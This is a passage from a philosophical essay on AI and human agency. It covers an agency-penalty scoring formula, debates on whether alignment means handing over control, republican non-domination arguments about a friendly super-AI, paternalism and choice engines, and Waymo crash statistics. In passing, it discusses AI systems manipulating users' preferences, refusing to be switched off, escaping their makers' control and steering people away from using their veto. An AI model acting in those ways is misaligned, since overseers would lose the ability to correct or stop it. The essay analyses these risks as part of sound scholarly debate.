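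However, the simulation assumed that the AI's suggestions make the suggested action more valuable. It shows what would follow if that were true and the influence were consistent, not that real assistants work this way. There is some evidence of influence in one direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write also moved their opinions towards the ones it suggested. The simulated people also received much more reward than they would have without the AI, so a critic could say that they found something good and stuck to it. The best reply is that they now depend on it, and would be badly placed if it stopped being rewarding.

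People would not necessarily notice what was happening. Mitelut and colleagues distinguish feeling in control from actually having control. In the 2023 version they suggested that evolution gave people the feeling as a rough guide to whether they have control, and that this guide could fail once a much more intelligent system was shaping their intentions. They also claimed that predicting what someone will do reduces that person's power. This seems too strong, because the danger comes from what the predictor can do and wants to do with the prediction. A friend who knows that you will order the fish has taken nothing from you, but a restaurant that used the same knowledge to charge you more would have.

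### Putting a price on lost agency

Mitelut and colleagues argue that a safe AI should assess each possible output twice, once for its immediate usefulness and once for its later effects on human agency. They define agency as a forward-looking ability to choose goals for one's own well-being, free from domination by others and with the means to reach those goals.

The 2023 version gives a formula. Each of a person's possible goals contributes some amount *f* to their agency, and their total agency is the sum of these amounts. To score an action, the AI estimates each amount as it would be afterwards and multiplies it by a weight *U* before adding them up:

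score = *U*₁*f*₁ + *U*₂*f*₂ + … + *U*ₖ*f*ₖ

The weight is 1 for any goal whose contribution stays the same or grows. For a goal whose contribution shrinks, the weight is a penalty, ζ, chosen by the designers. If they set ζ to minus infinity, no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss. The AI calculates this for everyone an action affects, adds the result to its ordinary estimate of how well the action serves people's intentions, and compares the totals.

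Suppose Mara's ability to work and her ability to travel each contribute 5. An assistant could rearrange her life so that work contributes 9 and travel only 3. If the assistant used a simple sum, it would make this change, because the total rises from 10 to 12. With ζ set to −1, the change scores 9 − 3 = 6, which is less than the 10 she has now, so the assistant leaves her life as it is.

When ζ is negative, the formula gives an AI a higher score for destroying an option than for damaging it. If the assistant made travel impossible for her, the score would be 9 − 0 = 9, which is better than 6. This happens because the penalty multiplies what is left of the option, not what the person has lost. Designers could fix this by subtracting an amount proportional to the loss.

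Other problems are harder to fix. The formula compares Mara's agency after the action with her agency before it, but she will lose some options to her illness whatever the assistant does. If ζ were minus infinity, every course of action would be forbidden, including doing nothing. An assistant that helped someone to marry or sell a house would also incur the penalty. It could exempt options that people really want to give up. But if Mitelut and colleagues are right that an AI can influence what people want, it could also influence what they want to give up.

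Mitelut and colleagues argue in *Position* that truthfulness and intent alignment together are not enough to prevent this kind of harm. That is plausible, because an adviser can steer people a long way just by choosing which true things to mention. In two appendices, they consider whether people would notice and resist, either by reasoning about their situation or because they have a psychological need for control, and find neither defence sufficient. They grant that agency would be difficult for an AI to calculate, but regard calculating it as a separate task from judging whether an answer is true or matches what the user meant.

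They have become more cautious about whether AI designers need to separate agency from other goals. In 2023 they wrote that designers need to do so in advance, but the abstract of *Position* says only that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for."

The 2023 version also makes a claim that is hard to reconcile with human choice as a safeguard. Because people may not notice their own loss of agency, it gives AI systems, rather than humans, more and more of the job of evaluating that agency. If an AI misjudged how much agency people had, those people would then have difficulty correcting it. For example, a patient who complained that she no longer decided anything might be told that, by the system's calculations, she had more agency than ever.

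### Whether an AI that learned people's values would protect their agency anyway

One reader of the 2023 argument replied that people already value agency, in that they like having several good options and choosing between them by ordinary reasoning. An AI that learned human values would learn this value too, so protecting agency would be a small part of a larger solution and would not need a separate one. Mitelut answered that agency needs priority, probably outside the usual process of optimisation, or other goals will gradually crowd it out. He added that human values are very flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how much agency people can lose.

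The reader's reply depends on the AI learning how much people value agency, including in situations they have never thought about, and on when it learns this. If the AI keeps updating its picture of what people want while influencing them, it may come to serve people who no longer mind having little say. It could avoid this by learning their values once and keeping them fixed, but then it couldn't follow changes they made for good reasons. So the reader has to assume that the AI can tell a change of mind it caused from one the person reached independently, or at least that it cares about the difference.

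Mitelut's answer assumes that designers can describe agency well enough without first describing what people value. Yet his definition refers to goals aimed at well-being, which already requires a view about what is good for someone. His answer also assumes that agency deserves priority over what people would themselves prefer. An AI that kept options open for a couple who just wanted to settle down would be overruling them to protect their agency. An AI could also exploit a score for agency, for example by giving people many options they would never use.

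The case for a separate penalty when an AI reduces human agency is that the AI has probably not learned human values perfectly. If it had, the penalty would add nothing. Engineers handle similar doubts with defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues describe as several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails others can still prevent harm. A penalty for lost agency could be such a layer even if it measured agency badly, as long as it failed in different cases from the AI's picture of human values. If designers built both from the same record of what users had approved of, they would probably fail in the same cases.

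### Whether alignment has to mean handing over control

Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, thinks the assumption applies to more than intentions. The philosopher Iason Gabriel had listed six things that an AI might align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Flint pointed out that in all six cases people tell the AI something about what they want, and the AI then acts on it. They hand over their agency at least until the job is done, even if they can stop the AI when they regret the handover, or if it regularly comes back for more instructions.

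Flint contrasted this with a parent whose child is playing in a sandpit. The parent removes a piece of broken glass but does not ask the child how the sand should look and then take over the digging. As the child learns over the years to handle sharp objects, the parent steps back and agency passes to the child. He wanted researchers to look for AI that would do the same for humanity.

Paul Christiano, who has done much to develop the idea of intent alignment, largely agreed with the aim of using AI to give people the time and safety to work out what they want before making important decisions. But he thought that while the child plays in the sandpit, other people are building factories and armies and seizing resources, and the child will inherit nothing unless the parent competes with them. Unless everyone agrees to hold back, which would take extreme coordination, people need an AI that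 can acquire resources for them and eventually hand those resources over. Christiano accepted giving up agency only as far as this situation requires, and said that strong enough coordination would fundamentally change the alignment problem.

Christiano and Flint disagree mostly about how much competition to expect. Christiano has to assume that the AI will pass on what it has gained, because by then nobody may be strong enough to force it to. He thought such an AI should not be much harder to build than one that gathers resources for itself, provided its makers can give it the motivation to help. Flint has to assume either that the sandpit can be protected from outsiders or that its owner can protect it without becoming the kind of powerful agent Flint is worried about.

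The analogy also raises the question of when the parent should step back. Another participant in the discussion objected that children grow up reliably, whereas people have wanted humanity to become wiser for thousands of years, with little success. Flint conceded much of this. He thought present-day humanity would do badly with more power than it already has, and that if people never became fit to run the world, the AI should never fade away. But if the AI decides whether people have grown up, they cannot correct its judgment on the question where a mistake would harm them most.

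A different participant argued that doubts about human judgment are also a reason to be wary of handing over control. People have no benevolent god to appoint, he said, so they must either run the world themselves or choose something else to run it. Anyone who thinks people are too foolish to run the world should also be nervous about them choosing a replacement, because that includes building the AI and checking that it is trustworthy. He concluded that people should rely on AI where human judgment is weakest, and keep more human control where nobody knows how to align an AI for the situation.

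### Being able to correct AI, and having more control in general

"Agency" can cover two different duties in this debate. One is to keep people able to correct AI, by inspecting it, overruling it, retraining it and switching it off. The other is to increase people's control over what happens in general, including their health, their work and how their country is run. Christiano wants AI to do both, by helping people find out whether they have built the right AI and correct any mistakes, and by helping them acquire resources and keep effective control of those resources.

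An AI could fulfil either duty while neglecting the other. A town might let an AI run its schools, roads and budget, but keep the power to switch it off at any council meeting. The townspeople could correct the AI, but they would decide very little. Another AI might give everyone better health and more money, but refuse to let anybody switch it off. The scoring formula could produce that refusal, since switching off a helpful AI would reduce many people's agency. An AI built around the formula would therefore need a separate rule that lets people shut it down.

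The argument from error supports the duty to keep AI correctable much more strongly than the duty to increase people's control. If nobody can be sure that an AI has the right goals, the ability to change them is valuable whatever they are. Giving people more control over the world makes them safer in some ways, because they can repair more kinds of damage, but it also allows them to make bigger mistakes. For example, an AI that helps someone build a weapon increases that person's agency. Supporters of the duty to increase control therefore need another argument as well, such as one that choice is good in itself.

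Official texts are clearest about people's ability to correct AI systems. Once Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies, providers will have to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not require anyone to have more choices than before.

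AI developers have gone somewhat further in describing how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI and, separately, to respect people's choices and support their agency. In a late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and rules out the use of its models to undermine human autonomy.

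The same companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, are narrower. In the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI's covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic's list is similar, and Google's adds harmful manipulation, the item closest to a concern with agency. None of the three frameworks includes a gradual loss of users' ability to decide for themselves.

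International scientific bodies treat autonomy as a subject to study. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, include risks to human autonomy among the risks that AI poses to society. They describe autonomy as "the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values" and to act accordingly, and add that it depends on being able to understand and plan. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists and other experts, covers seven subject areas, one of which groups autonomy with cultural and individual flourishing and child safety. The panel assesses evidence for governments, and listing autonomy as a subject does not by itself commit any government to preserving people's choices.

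Even the narrower duty requires more than a stop button, because someone has to notice when to press it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Some researchers suggest that organisations should run "reliance drills" to find out whether their staff still catch an AI's errors. If AI use erodes people's skills, they might lose the ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, although Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative. They also note that many people hand work to AI for convenience, so making them practise without it takes away some of that benefit.

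## The view that a benevolent AI ruler would still leave people unfree

Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic and not from a modern party, think that people who live at a ruler's mercy are unfree even if the ruler is always kind to them. They would therefore object to an AI that nobody could overrule, even if it never made a mistake. Someone who values human choice only as a safeguard against mistakes would have no reason to object to such an AI.

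### The kind master

Isaiah Berlin made famous the idea of freedom as non-interference, which means that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. Suppose a slave's master lets him work where he likes, marry whom he likes and keep his wages. By Berlin's definition, the slave is free for as long as this lasts. Republican philosophers reply that the slave only has permission, because his master could withdraw it at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. They define freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at will, whether or not they use it.

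Philip Pettit did much to revive this idea. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. His modern version of the kind master is an employer who could fire staff for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. The staff can speak only because the employer is willing to let them.

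The two accounts also differ about law. Laws interfere with everyone, but republicans think they need not dominate people who share control over them. A republican could therefore accept an AI that fines people for speeding under such laws, yet object to one that never interferes with people but has power over them that they don't control. Suppose Mara's hospital would follow System B's instructions over hers. Even if System B always leaves the decision to her, she chooses her treatment only with its permission.

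Pettit argues that domination makes a person unfree only when it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs, and gives that person good reason for fear or deference. He is responding to the objection that this account makes almost everyone unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the objection with gentle giants who could overpower their neighbours, and persuasive people who could talk the gullible out of their savings. Laws and social pressure usually protect the giant's neighbours well enough.

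Pettit also distinguishes being under a power from the possibility of coming under one. If an AI already controls a country's hospitals and could refuse anyone treatment, it dominates the patients. If a government might one day put an AI in that position, the patients have reason to worry, but the AI does not yet dominate them. On Pettit's view, the AI dominates the patients only if it knows it has this power, though the patients need not know.

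### Sparrow's argument

In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this account of freedom to superintelligent AI. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said that such machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and many people who worry about AI have asked how to make sure that it will at least be friendly. Sparrow argued that people would be unfree even if they solved this problem. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps:

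1. We should want freedom.
2. If so, we should not want to live under any dominating power.
3. If we should not want to live under such a power, we should not want there to be a friendly super-AI.
4. Therefore, we should not want there to be a friendly super-AI.

Two claims support premise 3. The first is that people who don't want to be dominated should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices. The second is that a friendly super-AI could interfere in this way. Interference is arbitrary here if the people affected have no reliable control over it, however good the AI's reasons are.

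If the argument works, people don't need to estimate how likely a super-AI is to be friendly. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane. Most of us accept a small risk of a crash because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was that hijackers would let everyone go after a few traumatic days, we would stay at home without asking about the odds.

### Luck's comparison with God

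Luck tests premise 3 by replacing the AI with God. He defines God minimally, as an agent with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI, who could intervene in the world but may never have done so. If Sparrow's reasons also apply to God, anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should want God not to exist. People who want God to exist would then have to reject one of its premises.

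Luck looks for a difference between the two cases in four places:

- **Benevolence.** Sparrow says a dictator who interferes only for our benefit is still a dictator. A perfectly good God would also be acting on his own judgment of what is good for us.
- **Consultation.** An AI could ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow replies that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, whereas they probably could not overthrow a superintelligence. They could not overthrow God either.
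- **Built-in limits.** Sparrow doubts that something that could never want to harm us would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that a perfectly good God could not want to do wrong and would still be an agent, and that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.
- **Equality.** Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. People would fail it with a superintelligence, and with God.

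Luck finds no difference between God and an AI ruler that would support premise 3 in one case but not the other, so he does not reject it. His comparison is a problem for believers, and for others who would like there to be a God, but a consistent republican can accept that God would be a master. The cases also differ in practice, because nobody is deciding whether to create God, and God is good by definition, whereas an AI's builders would have to make it good and find out whether they had succeeded.

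Luck's point about built-in limits is the most damaging to Sparrow, and it can be taken further than Luck does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks a restraint inside the powerful party reduces domination only if it disables them, as a deep-seated neurosis might. An AI that was incapable of overriding people's choices without their permission might therefore dominate nobody. An AI that was only incapable of acting against people's interests could still override Mara's choice for her own good, which Pettit counts as domination. The people who built the AI would also have to be unable to remove the restraint, or they would dominate everyone themselves. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, so this reply depends on engineering that nobody can guarantee.

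### Whether less freedom could be better

Luck's main objection is to premise 1. He imagines a future in which a friendly super-AI gives people wonderful technologies, luxury slowly corrupts them, and they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. They go ahead unless the AI is able to act against human interests, in which case it stops them. An AI with that ability dominates humanity, but Luck thinks the future with it is plainly better. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while still allowing for a dominator who would interfere only when that was right.

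A republican could reply that courts and police also stop atrocities, and that citizens can control them, but in Luck's example almost everyone is corrupt, so corrupt people would run any human check on the AI. A better reply is that the aliens also have a claim not to be dominated. Someone who wants as little domination as possible overall might approve of the AI's intervention without giving up the republican idea of freedom. Either way, the example shows that humanity's freedom from domination cannot outweigh everything else.

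Luck's other example is parenting. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because removing this power would also remove the care and intimacy that children need. This is much weaker support for a dominating AI, because children grow up and their parents are subject to legal oversight in the meantime. Luck himself accepts that benevolent domination may be permissible for children and not for adults. Philosophers of religion disagree about a similar comparison between God and parents. Nicholas Hadsell bases God's authority over people on his being their parent, but Swan argues in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* (2026) that this is the wrong model for mature rational creatures.

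The dispute depends partly on what "should not want" means. If it means that domination always counts against an arrangement, Sparrow's premises are plausible, but they show only that a friendly super-AI would be bad in one way. If it means that we should reject anything that dominates us, whatever else it brings, premise 2 is too strong, because benefits can outweigh a drawback. People who want quiet, for example, can still be right to want children. Sparrow therefore shows that an AI's friendliness would not make people free, but, as Luck shows, this doesn't settle whether to build it.

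Luck concludes that developing a friendly super-AI might still be very bad, and he is not confident that it would be the right kind of dominator. In his view, people do need to ask how likely a bad outcome is before they develop one.

### Whether the AI dominates or the people behind it

Most republican theorists think that only agents can dominate. Bad weather can ruin a person's plans without dominating that person. An AI with no will of its own might be only an instrument, in which case the domination would come only from the people who control it.

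But Pettit's idea of a will is not very demanding. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of those circumstances. It does not need to be able to make new plans. His example is a team of lifeguards with a ready response for each kind of emergency, who would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. This definition does not mention feelings or consciousness. An AI that decided who could swim, and represented its own power to do so, would seem to qualify.

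Some warehouses already use algorithms that assign work and cut the hours of people who fall behind, or even dismiss them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these workers typically have no way to contest the decisions. Some philosophers think that structures and systems can dominate people by themselves, whereas Pettit and his allies would say that somebody dominates the workers through the software. That description seems right if the manager can change the algorithm at will. It fits less well if every warehouse has to use similar software to stay in business.

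Studies of present-day AI differ over whether the systems or their developers dominate people. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues from Pettit's account that some apparently innocent AI systems dominate citizens, because basic liberties increasingly depend on them. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a Delft dissertation, instead identifies the developers as dominating the people who use AI systems or are affected by them, for instance in healthcare. Matthieu Queloz has warned that someone could use personal AI advisers to manipulate their users under conditions of unequal power. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. That condition matters to a republican, because a user who depends on the developer's willingness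 to honour a design is in much the same position as Pettit's employee.

Niko Kolodny, a critic of Pettit, thinks the more serious complaint is about subordination, or ranking below another person, and that only individual human beings can subordinate anyone. On his view, an AI could not be anyone's superior, but its owners could. He also thinks the stronger party can end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse their power. His objection to benevolent rulers is therefore much weaker than Pettit's, and someone who shares his view has less reason to fear a friendly AI than to fear the company that runs it.

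Both an AI and the people who control it can dominate others. A company might dominate its customers through an AI that obeys it, and a more capable AI might escape the company's control and dominate the company as well. Making an AI obedient therefore addresses only half of Sparrow's worry, because if it obeys six executives, everyone else still depends on their goodwill.

### Constitutional limits and an off-switch

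Republicans faced this problem with states long before anyone thought of AI. A state strong enough to protect citizens from one another is strong enough to dominate them. Pettit separates three powers that citizens would have to take away from it:

- the power to keep people within its borders against their will,
- the power to single people out instead of treating like cases alike,
- the power to choose whatever laws it likes for everyone.

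Constitutional rules and independent courts can deal with the first two. For the third, citizens need some control over who governs and must be able to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Pettit's test is whether people who lose out have good reason to think it was just tough luck. If an AI health service refused Mara a drug, she would need good reason to believe that a fair system she helps to control would also have refused it, rather than that the AI was indifferent to her.

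An AI official that took no bribes and treated like cases alike could leave citizens less subject to other people's whims. Pettit wondered in 1997, as Luck points out, whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could run the state he described. Frank Lovett has argued that public, reliably enforced rules reduce domination even without democracy. But somebody has to enforce those rules. If the AI could ignore its constitution at will, citizens would still depend on its goodwill, as they would under a kind master who had promised to treat them well.

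An off-switch would solve this problem, by giving people a power that does not depend on the AI's character, only if the AI could not stop them from using it and they could bear to use it. If a city's water, hospitals and food deliveries all depended on one AI, nobody would dare to switch it off. It also matters who holds the switch, since a switch in the company's headquarters gives only the company power over the AI.

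*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that when people never use their veto over an AI, whether they are still in charge depends on who caused it to go unused. They are in charge if they leave it alone because they are satisfied, but not if the AI has made sure they will never use it. This is a reply to a puzzle based on a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to interfere if you are about to choose differently, but never has to. You seem just as responsible for your choice as you would have been without him. By analogy, it might seem not to matter whether people have an AI veto they would never use.

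Thomas Simpson (2017) makes a more general objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, arguing that if the people are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that the people can act together only where they have a ready plan. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but the rules give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. This reply works better for some controls on AI than for others. A public vote that can only shut an AI down gives the majority no way to pick on Mara. But if the majority could give a superintelligence any order, she would have good reason to fear her neighbours.

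None of these measures makes interference impossible, but republicans don't require that. Laws against assault, for example, deter it without making it impossible. Pettit says that people under another's power have separate worries about how likely interference is and about being subject to that power at all. Safety research that makes an AI's motives more reliable addresses the first worry, but only controls in the hands of the people affected address the second.

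Suppose two AIs are equally unlikely to mistreat anyone, the first because it is good and the second because citizens can stop it. Someone who values human choice only as a safeguard has no reason to prefer the second, but a republican does. The best evidence for the republican view is that most people object even to a kind master. A sceptic can answer that we distrust kind masters because real ones were never that reliable, and that we can hardly imagine one who was. Readers who still object to a master whose kindness is certain have a reason to want control over AI, however good its character becomes.

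The principle of non-domination could also count against human control. *The Veto Variable* notes that a person who can veto an AI at any time and for any reason has the kind of power over it that republican philosophers condemn. If the AI were the kind of being that non-domination protects, people who kept an off-switch to secure their own freedom would be dominating it.

### Whether an AI could have the right to rule

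Being good at ruling does not give a ruler the right to rule. The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." A doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but she may not force you to eat it. In 2016, John Danaher worried that "algocracy," or government by algorithm, would leave people less able to take part in public decisions or understand them. Seth Lazar, who writes about the political philosophy of computing, holds that power is justified only when the right people exercise it in the right way and for good ends.

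Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that familiar theories of legitimate government all assume that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intelligence. John Rawls requires governments to justify the essentials of their power with reasons that citizens could accept, which is impossible if citizens cannot follow them. Pettit requires citizens to contest arbitrary interference, so they have to be able to recognise it. Parliaments that hand decisions to central banks can still judge how the bankers perform and take the power back. A superintelligence would understand the people supervising it far better than they understood it.

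Rost assesses a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct it, non-domination, a restricted remit, and resilience under stress. The authority fails four of them for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions could fix the problems with remit and resilience, but that giving citizens reasons they can understand and avoiding domination would require new political theory. Checks such as courts, auditors and an off-switch would also tend to fail together, because they all depend on somebody being able to tell that something has gone wrong.

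Failing any one of these six standards rules out an arrangement, and Rost admits that existing institutions do not meet all of them perfectly. Most citizens cannot follow a central bank's models, so they rely on economists who can and on seeing for themselves whether prices are rising. People might supervise a superintelligence similarly, by using weaker AI systems to examine its work and by judging the results they can observe. On Raz's theory of authority, a ruler can be legitimate because following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, so people could rely on a record of such results. But they would need to judge that record by some means the superintelligence did not control, and Rost mentions only partial success so far in getting weaker supervisors to oversee stronger models.

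## The view that AI should decide where it decides better

Knowing more may not give anyone the right to rule, but most decisions have little to do with ruling. When a doctor picks a drug or a taxi picks a lane, the people affected mainly want a good pick. Some philosophers would extend this to nearly every decision. They think choosing for yourself is worthwhile only if it makes your life better, so you should let an AI choose wherever it would reliably choose better.

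### Judging a choice by its results

Welfarism is the view that nothing matters in itself except how well lives go. Welfarists disagree about what makes a life go well. If making your own decisions is part of a good life, as Mill thought, a welfarist has a reason to leave decisions to people. The case for having AI make people's choices depends on a version of welfarism in which agency is valuable only for its results.

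One such version says that people's lives go well when they get what they prefer. *Humanity Compatible* (Wright 2023) describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's model of AI, which is based on this idea. Economists have shown that if a person's preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*, we can describe her as maximising a "utility function", which gives each possible future a number. Russell's AI would estimate this function from what she says and does, and help her maximise it. It would never be certain its estimate was right, so it would have a reason to ask her before acting.

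That reason gets weaker as the AI improves. Suppose Mara's preferred treatment is worth 10 to her, the other is worth 6, and the worry and effort of being asked take away 1. If System B asks and she answers correctly, she ends up with 9. If it is 70% sure of her preference and acts without asking, she can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so it should ask. Once it is more than 75% sure, it should act without asking. A welfarist who accepts these numbers will say that asking above that threshold is only for the sake of appearances.

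Wright objects that this model misrepresents what a refusal is. In her example, a patient refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. The AI may infer that the patient "really wants" the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright, who follows Kant, thinks the AI should first respect the patient's decision and then help her with her fear. A welfarist can reply that the AI would also count how much the patient hates being forced. But then her refusal is only one more consideration to weigh against the benefits, and a large enough benefit would outweigh it.

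### Conly's case for taking options away

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, makes the best-known recent case for overriding people's choices for their own good. She starts with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he doesn't believe your warning, you should still grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary decisions are essentially the same. People smoke, overeat and fail to save because of errors in their thinking, and end up without the health and solvency they themselves want.

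Telling people the facts would be a better solution if it worked. Conly points out that about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite decades of public education and high cigarette prices, and that most smokers wish they had never started. She would therefore ban cigarettes. In *Why Paternalism is Justified* (2013), she asks how letting a person wreck his own goals shows respect for him.

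Many people accept paternalism about seat belts and prescription drugs but want to keep it out of the rest of life. Conly considers several places to draw the line and finds only differences of degree, such as between being informed and being uninformed, or between making cigarettes too expensive to buy and banning them. She concludes that paternalism is justified whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological harm of being coerced.

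Conly was writing about governments, and an AI would strengthen her argument against one objection. In a review quoted in The Dish's *The Nanny State's #1 Fan* (2013), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that coercion is blunt while people's tastes and situations vary enormously. For example, a law against large debts stops both the reckless borrower and the medical student who will easily repay, but a personal AI could tell them apart.

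An AI would weaken Conly's argument in another way. Conly reassures readers who fear despotism that everyone has the same cognitive flaws, so those flaws don't justify giving one group power over another. She says paternalistic laws should come from an elected government. Her reassurance depends on there being no superior decision-maker, but an AI without those flaws would be one. Anyone who extends her argument to AI therefore needs some other reason to keep voters in charge.

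### Steering people instead of forcing them

Sunstein, who popularized "nudging" with the economist Richard Thaler, prefers a milder use of AI. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he proposes AI "choice engines" to help consumers who lack information or have predictable biases. These consumers harm their future selves, and he calls such harms "internalities". For example, someone might buy the cheapest fridge and then pay far more for electricity over the next ten years. A choice engine could list a more efficient fridge first, and the buyer could still choose the cheap one.

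Sunstein wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a lot of freedom, because consumers care about different things. He argues in *Liberal AI* (2026) that they can respect autonomy and dignity while improving welfare. But in *Brave New World?* (2025) he goes further, saying that an engine might also take account of harm to others, and might "nudge or require" consumers to do so. Requiring it, for example by blocking the sale of the fridge, would take the choice away from the consumer.

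Conly thinks nudging combines the worst features of the alternatives because it manipulates people, which doesn't respect their reasoning, and leaves the bad options open, so many people still take them. Sunstein mainly worries that self-interested designers could use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct. For instance, a shop's engine might recommend whichever fridge earned the shop the most.

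Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* focuses more on the risks of a choice engine that works. It points out that Sunstein's liberalism rests on the claim that people know their own interests best, while a choice engine is useful because it can identify those interests better than they can. If so, the better the engine gets, the less reason there is to let people ignore it. Most people would also stop checking recommendations that were nearly always right. They would still be free to choose otherwise, but that freedom might have little effect on what they bought.

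Sunstein fairly replies that forcing people to choose can be paternalistic too. *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* observes that some people would rather not choose, and will even pay someone else to do it. A hospital that made Mara study forty pages about her treatments because deciding was good for her would be overriding her choice.

### Choices with no good option

John Danaher, who had warned about government by algorithm, later argued that machines could spare people some terrible decisions. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he says that people cope with tragic choices by telling themselves that the choice was not tragic, passing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Each approach has drawbacks. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients could hand the decision to a colleague, but the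 colleague would then bear the distress. Danaher thinks delegating such choices to autonomous machines has less serious drawbacks.

But people get this relief only if they accept a "responsibility gap", where something terrible has happened and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Most writers want to close such gaps, whereas Danaher thinks some are welcome. A legal scholar who had herself argued for closing them notes in a review for Jotwell that he is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, not legal liability. One can exist without the other, so a hospital could pay compensation to the dead patient's family without anyone having to feel that they killed the patient.

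This argument is more persuasive for the doctor at the bedside than for the people above her, who have to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first. That choice is also tragic, but a committee can make it calmly, in advance, without knowing who will die. A responsibility gap could also help a health minister who bought too few ventilators avoid blame for the deaths.

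Designers also cannot assume that an AI will reflect the range of views people hold about such cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on choices between patients who need a transplant. Asking one model repeatedly did not reproduce the variety of human answers. A hospital system that relied on one model might therefore settle every case in the same contestable way, whereas doctors would have disagreed.

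### Driving

The best evidence for this view comes from driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the crashes in its federally required reports with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

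On these figures, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

Waymo calculated these figures itself. For injury crashes, it raises the figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. That percentage is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without this correction, the reduction would still be roughly 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

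The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, independently analyzed earlier data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial scrapes, leaving 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. In San Francisco its crash rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the Austin sample was small.

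IIHS still had to use mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can work out how often their cars crash, and the results shouldn't be extended to driverless cars in general. The human figures also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver who switches to Waymo gains less than the average driver does, although she also gains a lot if drunk drivers near her switch.

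Driving is an unusually favourable case for replacing human decisions with an AI's. Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, so there is little dispute about what "better" means. Bad driving also kills other people, so a law restricting it need not be paternalistic. And passengers still decide where to go. The evidence gives someone who just wants to get home a strong reason to let the car drive. It is much less useful for deciding whether an AI should choose her job, because people disagree about what makes a choice of job successful.

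### Patients who cannot choose

Medicine provides a closer test of System B, because researchers have tried to predict what patients would choose. When a patient loses the capacity to decide, for example after a severe stroke, a relative usually decides. In many places the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If an algorithm can predict the patient's choice better than a relative can, a welfarist will want its prediction to have at least some influence on the decision.

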